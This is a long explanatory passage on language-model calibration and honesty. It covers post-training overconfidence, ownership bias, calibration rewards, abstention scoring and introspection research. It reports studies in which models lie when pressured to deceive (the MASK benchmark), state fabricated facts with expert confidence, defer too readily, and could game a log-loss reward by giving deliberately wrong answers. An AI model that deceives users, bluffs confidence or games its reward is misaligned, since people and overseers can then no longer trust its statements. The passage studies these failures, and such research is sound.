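The plots show output probabilities, but people who use a chatbot usually see only a confident or hesitant tone, or a percentage if they ask for one. An assistant can therefore be overconfident in two separate ways. Its output probabilities can exceed its accuracy, as in case B, where training for reward turns a 70/30 split between two candidate towns into 99/1. Its stated confidence can also exceed its accuracy, whatever its output probabilities are. An assistant could name the same town in every sample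 and still say it is only 70% sure, or it could split 70/30 across samples and claim to be certain each time.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured both failures in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU exam questions to compare the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the Assistant's turns.

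Besides reading the output probabilities, they asked for confidence in three ways: as the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer, as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. They scored all four options of each question, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25%. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over the six models.

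| | Output probabilities | Probability of "True" | Stated percentage | Seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, answer in the Assistant's turn | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | – | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in the error of the output probabilities. It added 0.13 to the error, while accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. The chat template added another 0.03, while accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The increase in error varied a lot between models. With the template, the error went from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma model but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama.

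Even before post-training, the base models' stated percentages had an error of 0.39, more than six times the error of their output probabilities. This fits Sune's point that a base model copies the numbers people write. Post-training raised the average error to 0.61, the same as that of a model that gave 86% to every option, right or wrong.

### The same answer in another speaker's turn

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which only the speaker changed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer either in the Assistant's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the Assistant's turn, which they call an ownership bias. The difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18 for percentages and 27 for the seven phrases.

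The gap also appeared on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, with averages from 7.5 to 20 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on how the question was asked. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with users, would have produced the opposite result.

On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options in the Assistant's turn, so three in four of the models' "own" answers were wrong, and a good model would not have chosen most of those. The bias therefore comes from the answer's position in the conversation, not from any trace of how the model arrived at it. The wording may also contribute, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

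Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to improve calibration. After the model answers, they show it the answer again as part of a user's message and ask for its confidence there. This requires no training and lowered the average calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three ways of asking.

Much of that improvement may come from lower confidence alone. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. That share is 25% here whoever gives the answer, so any general drop in confidence reduces the error by the same amount. The percentages fell by 18.1 points and their calibration error by 17.9.

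The Brier score, where lower is better, also reflects whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Giving 25% to every option would score 0.1875. With the remedy, only five of the 18 combinations of six models and three ways of asking beat that. Two of the five are the Qwen models with the seven phrases, which scored 0.06. So the remedy makes an assistant less overconfident, but usually doesn't make its stated confidence a good guide to which answer is right.

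### Invented facts as expert testimony

In the essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a reason assistants would trust their own answers too much. The argument begins with pretraining, where all the text comes from outside the model and can contain facts the model hasn't learned.

Suppose a document opens with a Princeton professor who introduces a branch of physics the reader has never heard of and names its best simulation method. The reader can infer that the professor will keep treating this method as the best, and that it probably is the best. A model that makes the same inferences will predict the rest of the document better. Pretraining therefore teaches it to treat what it has read so far as evidence about the world.

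When a model generates text, any claim in it that the model hadn't learned is made up. But the model still has the habit from pretraining of treating the text it reads as evidence about the world. Post-training makes this habit more harmful by training the model to write as an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about. nostalgebraist compares post-training to a subtler version of the prompt "You are a highly capable expert". The model then treats its own invention as a claim from someone who would know. It is also less likely to write "whoops, I was wrong", because the expert it is imitating wouldn't have made the mistake.

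Case B shows how large the effect could be. Once the model has written the name of its favoured town, treating the writer as a certain expert raises that town's probability from 70% to 100%. If the writer is equally likely to be someone who picks one of the two towns at random, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 87.5\%.$$

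If the model is certain that the writer picks at random, its confidence in the name stays at 70%. This is the correct figure when the model produced the name itself, because its choice depended only on what it had already learned about the district. Switching from an even mixture of expert and random writer to certainty that the writer is an expert would add 12.5 points of confidence, though the model would have no new information about the district.

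nostalgebraist adds a practical difficulty. To demonstrate a correct answer, an annotator needs to know the fact. To demonstrate "I don't know" in the right places, the annotator also needs to know what the model knows. A model trained only on correct answers learns to give the facts it has and to bluff about the rest. One possible solution is a second round of training on the model's own answers, which would encourage caution where those answers were wrong or varied from sample to sample.

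The essay presents this as one cause among several. It also says that a model's own text can be informative to some extent, since reasoning step by step can bring in things the model had learned but wasn't using. A reader pointed to an example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began a sentence that called for a fact it hadn't yet worked out, then stopped and worked it out. A confident expert's finished article would seldom contain such a moment, so the habit nostalgebraist describes can change.

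The ownership bias fits the argument well. If the Assistant is an expert and the user is somebody with a question, the same answer is stronger evidence in the Assistant's turn than in the user's. If the argument is right, the gap should close when the user's message credits the answer to a leading authority. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence that post-trained models recognise their own text is harder to reconcile with this argument. G. and Lindsey found lower entropy on a model's own text even when all the models they compared were writing as the same character, such as a scientist. A model that can detect its own text could discount it as a source of new information. Perhaps the network can detect its own text but doesn't use this ability to discount it, in which case the argument needs only a small change.

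### Consistency and the pay for sounding sure

A simpler explanation of the ownership bias is that the Assistant sticks to what it has said. People seldom give an answer and then rate it as unlikely to be correct, so a model that predicts a consistent speaker will state high confidence in any answer that appears in that speaker's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret their result similarly.

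In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model's confidence. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered the same question again with its first answer either visible or hidden. They measured its confidence from its output probabilities, which they had calibrated beforehand. When the first answer was hidden and the model received no other advice, its confidence stayed calibrated. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high on average, and it never changed its answer.

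They then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Across all the kinds of advice they gave, Gemma had changed 13% of its own answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the answers were attributed to another model, it changed 33% of the visible ones and 31% of the hidden ones.

An ideal reasoner would do roughly the reverse, because its own earlier answer gives it no new information, while another model's answer is a second opinion. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. A defender of nostalgebraist could reply that Gemma treats itself as an expert and the other model as a mediocre source. Attributing the answer to a geographer would test that explanation.

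When the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. They also gave it advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. When Gemma could see its answer, the drop was still twice as large as it should have been, after an adjustment for the boost from seeing the answer. An assistant can therefore sound too sure until somebody objects and then give way too easily, which an expert who is never wrong would not do. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the model to defer.

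An assistant could also learn overconfidence directly from people's preferences. Many developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the assistant to get high scores from it. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that such reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. As with the choice of food, even a slight preference for "95%" over "70%" could greatly change what the assistant writes.

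This explains the general rise in stated confidence after post-training more directly than nostalgebraist's argument does. It may also explain part of the ownership bias, since training rewards the Assistant for being confident in its own answers but not in the user's. It can't explain why base models already state percentages badly. Each of the three explanations probably accounts for some of the overconfidence, but the experiments so far don't show how much.

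### What a stated percentage reports

When an assistant states its confidence as a percentage, the number could come from the network's estimate of its own accuracy, or it could be the number that a knowledgeable assistant would plausibly give. If it comes from the network's estimate, it should vary from question to question with other signs of the model's uncertainty.

A language model's stated confidence is only weakly related to the probability it assigns to its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. The average correlation between this rating and the probability of the chosen answer was 0.135. Post-trained models had a slightly higher correlation than base models, but their stated confidence was worse calibrated, with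 an average error of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

Praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks at the start of the prompt raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their output probabilities. Telling the models to reflect their internal probabilities did not significantly help. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that elaborate prompting can't close the gap between how confident a model sounds and how confident it is internally.

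The correlation is low partly because post-trained models often have output probabilities near 1 and ratings near 10, which leaves little variation to correlate. The ratings do contain some information. When Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times, weighting the votes by the stated scores raised accuracy from 73%, for a simple majority vote, to 78%.

Experiments inside the network give better evidence that the confidence a model states isn't pure imitation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, mostly on trivia. They copied the network's activations from the line break just after an answer it was unsure of to the line break just after an answer it was sure of. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Interventions at the position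 where the model begins its answer had no such effect.

The model therefore evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, before it reads the request for a rating. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But a separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. The stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average token probability. The experiments also don't establish what the model is evaluating, which might be the chance that the answer is true or how sure a person who gave that answer would sound.

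Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that language models encode a good estimate of their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained one linear probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even when the prompt never mentioned confidence. The two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the activations. Such directions are common in a space with thousands of dimensions, but Miao and Ungar also compared larger groups of directions and found them about as far apart as random ones.

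When Miao and Ungar asked the models to rate their confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the models' activations became opposed. They call this reasoning contamination. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they measured the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause.

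The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and adjusted the model's activations until it stated roughly that number. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The result shows that the network contains enough information to compute a calibrated percentage. It doesn't show that the model is hiding a belief, because they trained the probe on the model's record of right and wrong answers, and the probe may only be detecting how hard the question is.

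*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated confidence and output-based confidence as two partial readings of a richer internal signal. Neither added much to what could be predicted from the activations before the answer. But a ranking based on those activations placed right answers above wrong ones only 59% of the time, so in that experiment there was little hidden information about correctness to recover.

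A study of other kinds of self-description suggests checking for imitation by testing whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour better than answers about other AIs do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as give in to a user's objection, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

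Those self-descriptions concern behaviour, and confidence in a particular answer may work differently. Kadavath and colleagues found a little model-specific information when they trained models to predict their own success. It would still be useful to apply the same control to percentages, by asking a model for both its own chance of being right and a typical assistant's. If the two numbers are the same, they describe the character more than the network.

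### Training a model to state its confidence

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because a wrong answer costs the same at 55% as at 99%. Damani and colleagues at MIT changed that in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, give an answer and state a confidence $q$. Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

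$$R = a - (q-a)^2,$$

which is the ordinary reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the likeliest answer. These are the values for case B when the model names its favoured town:

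| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

Naming the other town and correctly stating 30% would earn only 0.09. The best policy is to name the favoured town every time and state 70%, close to the "probably A" that Christiano wanted. The output probabilities can sharpen to 99/1 without hiding anything from the user, because the answer itself now states the uncertainty about the fact.

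Not every proper scoring rule works here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that log loss would reward a model for giving deliberately wrong answers with confidence near zero. Suppose the likeliest answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a log-loss penalty in nats, giving that answer at 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the likeliest answer's chance of being right is below about 65%. With the Brier penalty, giving the likeliest answer with confidence equal to its chance of being right, $p$, earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows more generally which combinations of correctness and confidence rewards resist gaming.

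Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and that RLCR substantially improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from the training data. But if the answer key contains the popular falsehood from case C, a model that learns to predict the key will state high confidence in that falsehood.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start with nearly all their stated confidences in a narrow range and stay that way throughout training. If only 1% of replies contain a number outside that range, a batch of eight replies will include at least one about 8% of the time, so there is rarely an alternative to reward. The paper proposes CalibSFT, which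 first trains the model on demonstrations whose confidences cover the whole scale, before reinforcement learning starts.

Another obstacle is that a common training algorithm gives each reply one score and applies it to every token. Under the RLCR reward, a right answer with a badly chosen confidence of 30% gets 0.51, while a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.09. Training will usually make the first reply more likely, including its badly chosen number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that written numbers are an inefficient way to train calibration, and proposes reading the confidence from the network in a form that the scoring rule can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the written number and the Brier reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

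Log loss can repair calibration too, if developers return to it after reinforcement learning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, further trained a post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on correct answers to seven kinds of task, and on judging whether answers were correct. For tasks with longer answers, they used correct solutions the model had written. The average calibration error of its output probabilities fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

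They also tried a common form of reinforcement learning (GRPO) and DPO on the same data. They write in their abstract that both degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but in their results both lowered the calibration error, GRPO to 0.135 and DPO to 0.117. Only DPO made the model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so more of it could do only limited further harm. The repair is also easier than it would be in general use, since the tests covered the same seven tasks as the training.

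Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look something up. Before the improvement, most confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the confidence threshold for a lookup from 1% to 90% only increased the share of trivia questions looked up from 21.5% to 31%. Afterwards, with a threshold of 70%, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it could have had from looking up all of them.

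*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the spread of answers directly, without asking the model for a number. The method samples several replies to each question and rewards correct replies for agreeing with one another and incorrect ones for disagreeing. In case B, this discourages the 99/1 split, because the model's replies would agree on the wrong town in three districts out of ten.

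## Whose uncertainty an honest assistant should report

Training with a Brier reward can make an assistant calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The assistant could still be dishonest, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI speech, calls a system truthful if it says what is true, honest if it says what it believes, and undeluded if it believes what is true. A system with false beliefs can therefore still be honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write $S$ for a statement, $B$ for the speaker's belief and $T$ for the truth. A belief is accurate if $B = T$, and a statement is a lie if $S \neq B$ and the speaker wants someone to accept it.

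Here are four invented speakers, each answering 100 two-choice questions:

| Speaker | True answers | Calibrated to fact? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 100 myths and repeats them with certainty | 0 | No | Yes |
| Knows every answer, gives 30 wrong ones on purpose, says "70% sure" each time | 70 | Yes | No |
| Knows every answer and gives it, but says "70% sure" each time | 100 | No | No |
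| Is 70% sure of its favoured answers, gives them and says so | 70 | Yes | Yes |

The first speaker is only honest, the second is only calibrated, and the third is only truthful, because its answers are true but it misstates its own confidence. The fourth is honest and calibrated, even though 30 of its answers are false.

### Calibration by imitation

The second speaker might be imitating a calibrated person who knows less than it does. Lin and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they remarked that a calibrated model can still show a certain kind of dishonesty. They define an honest model strictly, as one that can put into words everything it represents internally and misrepresents none of it.

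They thought imitation was unlikely to explain their own results with GPT-3, because the model was reasonably calibrated on varied questions. The questions were about arithmetic, and GPT-3 was much worse at arithmetic than people, so copying how sure people sound would have produced the wrong percentages. They trained it to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, of which it typically got 21% right. Then they tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where it typically got 65% right. Its Brier score there was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for always stating the same confidence. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for a constant confidence.

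This makes imitation of people unlikely, but GPT-3 could have been imitating a calibrated observer of GPT-3. The training label for each answer was the model's success rate on that type of problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. A model could fit these labels by learning which types of problem it tends to fail, without evaluating each answer. But simple cues such as the size of the numbers didn't explain the results, and fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. So GPT-3 probably had some of the relevant information already, though the experiment can't show that its percentages expressed a belief about each answer.

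### The argument for leaving out the author

In case A, the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% only because some likely authors are mistaken. An assistant that told the user "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra" would be misreporting what it has learned. The user asked about Australia and the Assistant is answering, so what a careless tourist would have written shouldn't lower the Assistant's stated confidence.

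In the notation of the earlier sections, the assistant should report the weight on each state of the world, added up over authors:

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_a P(a, w \mid x).$$

This gives 100% for the true answer in cases A and C, and 70% for the favoured town in case B, where the network hasn't learned which town is the district's seat. The output probability $P(y \mid x)$ is 70/30 in all three cases.

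An honest assistant should leave out uncertainty about who is writing the reply, but not uncertainty about who wrote its sources. Suppose a model has seen only one page that names a district's seat. There is a 70% chance that the page is a serious gazetteer and a 30% chance that it is a parody, which would name the wrong town. All of the model's doubt about the seat then comes from not knowing who wrote the page, and an honest assistant has to report that doubt. The sum already includes it, because the reliability of the sources affects the weight on each $w$. The assistant should also express doubt about what the user meant, usually by asking a question.

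The argument also makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the weights on states of the world are the speaker's beliefs, that the Assistant has the same information as the network, and that the question has a factual answer.

### Whether the belief is the network's or the Assistant's

Shanahan and colleagues treat a chatbot's conversation as role-play and apply ordinary words such as "believes" to the character, without attributing human traits to the network. Marks and colleagues likewise consider it risky to attribute beliefs to a language model, but sensible to discuss what a character in one of its stories believes. The Assistant is such a character, so on this view an honest Assistant says what the Assistant believes.

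But a character's beliefs can be indeterminate. The chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object when it has settled on none. The claim is false, but the character may have no belief about the object for its later answers to contradict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a related point about measurement. It defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. It calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a system assesses to be true.

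The role-play view can be right about how the Assistant's replies are produced without weakening the case for honest ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions. Performative assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay or a game, break no honesty norm even if they are false. But an assertion is performative only if both parties know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's views. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine takes the reply as sincere, so honesty norms still apply to it even if the model produces all its replies by role-play.

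Critics of the role-play view, such as G. and Lindsey, argue that post-training brings the network and the character it plays closer together. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives them some support. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of bread to the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The Assistant's claim about its intention depended on the network's internal state as well as on the text. A defender of role-play can reply that a network might use its own state to decide what a character would say, but in that case the character's reports can still carry information about the network.

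Marks and colleagues also consider views on which the gap is wider. The network may have its own goals and only play the Assistant, or it may simulate another persona that has its own goals and plays the Assistant. In either case, the Assistant could be sincere while whatever directs it is not. They don't think current evidence settles the matter.

Ren and colleagues avoid the question by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to deceive. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral words, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. No leading model of early 2025 was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation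 tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

The definition identifies the Assistant's belief, which may differ from what the network has learned. In case C, an Assistant that always repeats the myth about the Great Wall in neutral conversation counts as honest and mistaken, even if the network has learned the correct fact. In case A, a model that sampled its answers at 70/30 would give the same answer to all three neutral questions only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, the test would record "no belief", as it would in case B.

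### An Assistant that knows less or more than the network

*Truthful AI* considers a spokesperson who misleads the public by sincerely repeating claims that the company knows are false. A user can be misled in the same way when a network encodes a fact but plays an Assistant who doesn't know it. The model trained on archaic bird names is an example, if its Assistant sincerely believed that there were 38 states.

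The network can also model the Assistant as having knowledge that the network lacks. Suppose it models the Assistant as an expert who has certainly learned the seat of every district. Such an expert would name a town without hesitation, so the network does too. The character is sincere, but its certainty is fictional, and in three districts out of ten the user gets the wrong town with no warning.

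An honest character is therefore enough only if its beliefs about the world match the network's information. Lin and colleagues require a model to communicate what it represents internally, which makes the network's information the standard. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence "than it actually has", where "it" could mean the character or the network. For a factual question, the network's information is the better standard because it determines how likely the answer is to be right. A user who asks for a Victorian's opinion has knowingly chosen the character's beliefs as the standard instead.

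A standard for honesty could also avoid referring to beliefs. *Truthful AI* describes AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for. If graders reward the Great Wall myth, training selects for it, and a reply that repeats it counts as a "lie" whatever the network or the Assistant believes. It is easier to hold a company to this standard than to one about hidden beliefs. But someone has to know the truth to apply it, so it helps little on questions where the AI knows more than the people checking it.

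### Taste and contested values

If 70% of critics like a film, a model's uncertainty about whether the next review will be positive may be entirely uncertainty about who is writing it. An assistant that left out this kind of uncertainty could give only its own verdict on the film. Someone choosing a film would probably learn more from being told that 70% of critics like it.

The assistant can report the spread honestly by stating it directly. "About seven in ten critics liked it" is a claim about critics, and the assistant can be more or less sure of it. "I'm 70% sure it's good" is a different claim and would be confusing here. The figure can't come straight from a post-trained model's output, because a slight preference among graders could have turned 70/30 into something close to 100/0. Even a base model estimates what people publish, and people who publish reviews may not resemble other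 viewers.

Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a system that talks to very many people could make their opinions more alike. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, and wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree. These demands are compatible as long as the assistant can tell which parts of a question are factual. Answering "opinions differ" about the Great Wall would describe people accurately but mislead the reader about the wall. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends on both facts and values. The assistant should give its own confidence about how much fluoride reduces tooth decay, and describe the range of views on whether a city may decide this for its residents.

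Sometimes the user has already chosen whose answer the assistant should give. Someone who asks what a tarot card means wants the answer tarot readers would give, and Anthropic doesn't consider it deceptive for Claude to give that answer without discussing whether tarot works. The user can still ask Claude whether it thinks tarot works.

A harder problem is that people disagree about which questions have factual answers. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false. If they are right, an assistant can have world uncertainty about a moral question, and reporting the spread of human opinion isn't a substitute for reporting that uncertainty.

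### When to answer and when to abstain

Users often prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but tests of language models seldom give credit for it. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this grading. The tenth gives partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply with invented facts. Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and would guess 6 of the other 30 correctly. Guessing raises its score from 70 to 76 and adds 24 false statements.

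Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model that guesses now scores 76 − 72 = 4, and the one that abstains keeps its 70.

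In case B the favoured town has a 70% chance of being right, so naming it has an expected score of −0.2, and the assistant should abstain. In case A the output shows the same 70%, but the network has the fact, so answering "Canberra" earns 1. The table gives the expected scores of four policies at this threshold:

| Policy | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if no answer has an output probability above 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
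| Always give the most probable answer | 1 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Sample an answer | −0.2 | −0.68 | −1.8 |
| Answer if one state of the world has more than 75% of the weight | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last policy uses the right $p$. The first policy avoids errors by withholding two facts that the network has. It also depends on the output being 70/30. After the sharpening described earlier, the favoured town in case B would have 99.2%, so the assistant would answer and lose 0.2 points on average.

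Some exams for people penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is unstated, no single model is best, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. When the instructions give a threshold, one model can be best at every level by answering only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

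Behavioural calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either. The earlier model knew a hundred answers but spread its output 70/30 because it couldn't identify the author, and its top answer was right 70 times. If it compared its output probabilities with the threshold, it would answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%, just as a calibrated model should, but by abstaining it would be saying "I don't know" about a hundred things it knew.

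A less specific answer can be better than either choice. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that "I don't know" amounts to naming the set of all possible answers, and that there are smaller sets between that and a single answer. Their method samples answers, groups them by meaning, adds groups until the set is large enough, and has a model write a claim that covers the set. Asked for the largest US city, a model that leans towards Los Angeles might say "a coastal city", which is also true of New York. By being less specific, a model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions.

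In case B, the answer "one of two towns in the north of the district" could be true and useful. In case A, the samples would include Sydney, so the method might produce "a city in south-eastern Australia", which is also true but leaves out a fact that the network had learned. Like semantic entropy, the method needs samples that reflect only uncertainty about the world.

### What turns "I don't know" on and off

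An assistant might say "I don't know" because the network lacks a fact, or because modest assistants say such things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism behind such answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. The name was unfamiliar, but a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When asked the same thing in the Assistant role, the model apologised and said it had no definitive record of him.

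The researchers found a group of features that promote "can't answer" replies. Chat formatting activates these features by default, and unfamiliar names activate them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "hypothetical".

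Other researchers found directions in a base model's activations that distinguish known from unknown entities. Changing activations along these directions could make the chat version refuse to answer questions about known people, or invent details about unknown ones. Post-training apparently connected the Assistant's refusals to a signal that pretraining had produced. This is good evidence that an assistant's "I don't know" can depend on what the network has learned.

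However, the signal reflects how familiar a name is, and a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Asked about a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The account is incomplete, since activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong.

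If this is how most refusals work, an assistant should handle cases A and B fairly well, because Australia is familiar and the district is not. It should do worse on an obscure question about a famous place, such as who was mayor of Sydney in a given year of the 19th century. Instructions alone don't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

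### Reports on internal states

An assistant reports the network's uncertainty only if its words depend on the network's state in the right way. Lindsey sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the state did. The influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier replies doesn't qualify. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words, though Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

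The main experiment tested whether models notice a change to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed, and that they often added details they may have invented.

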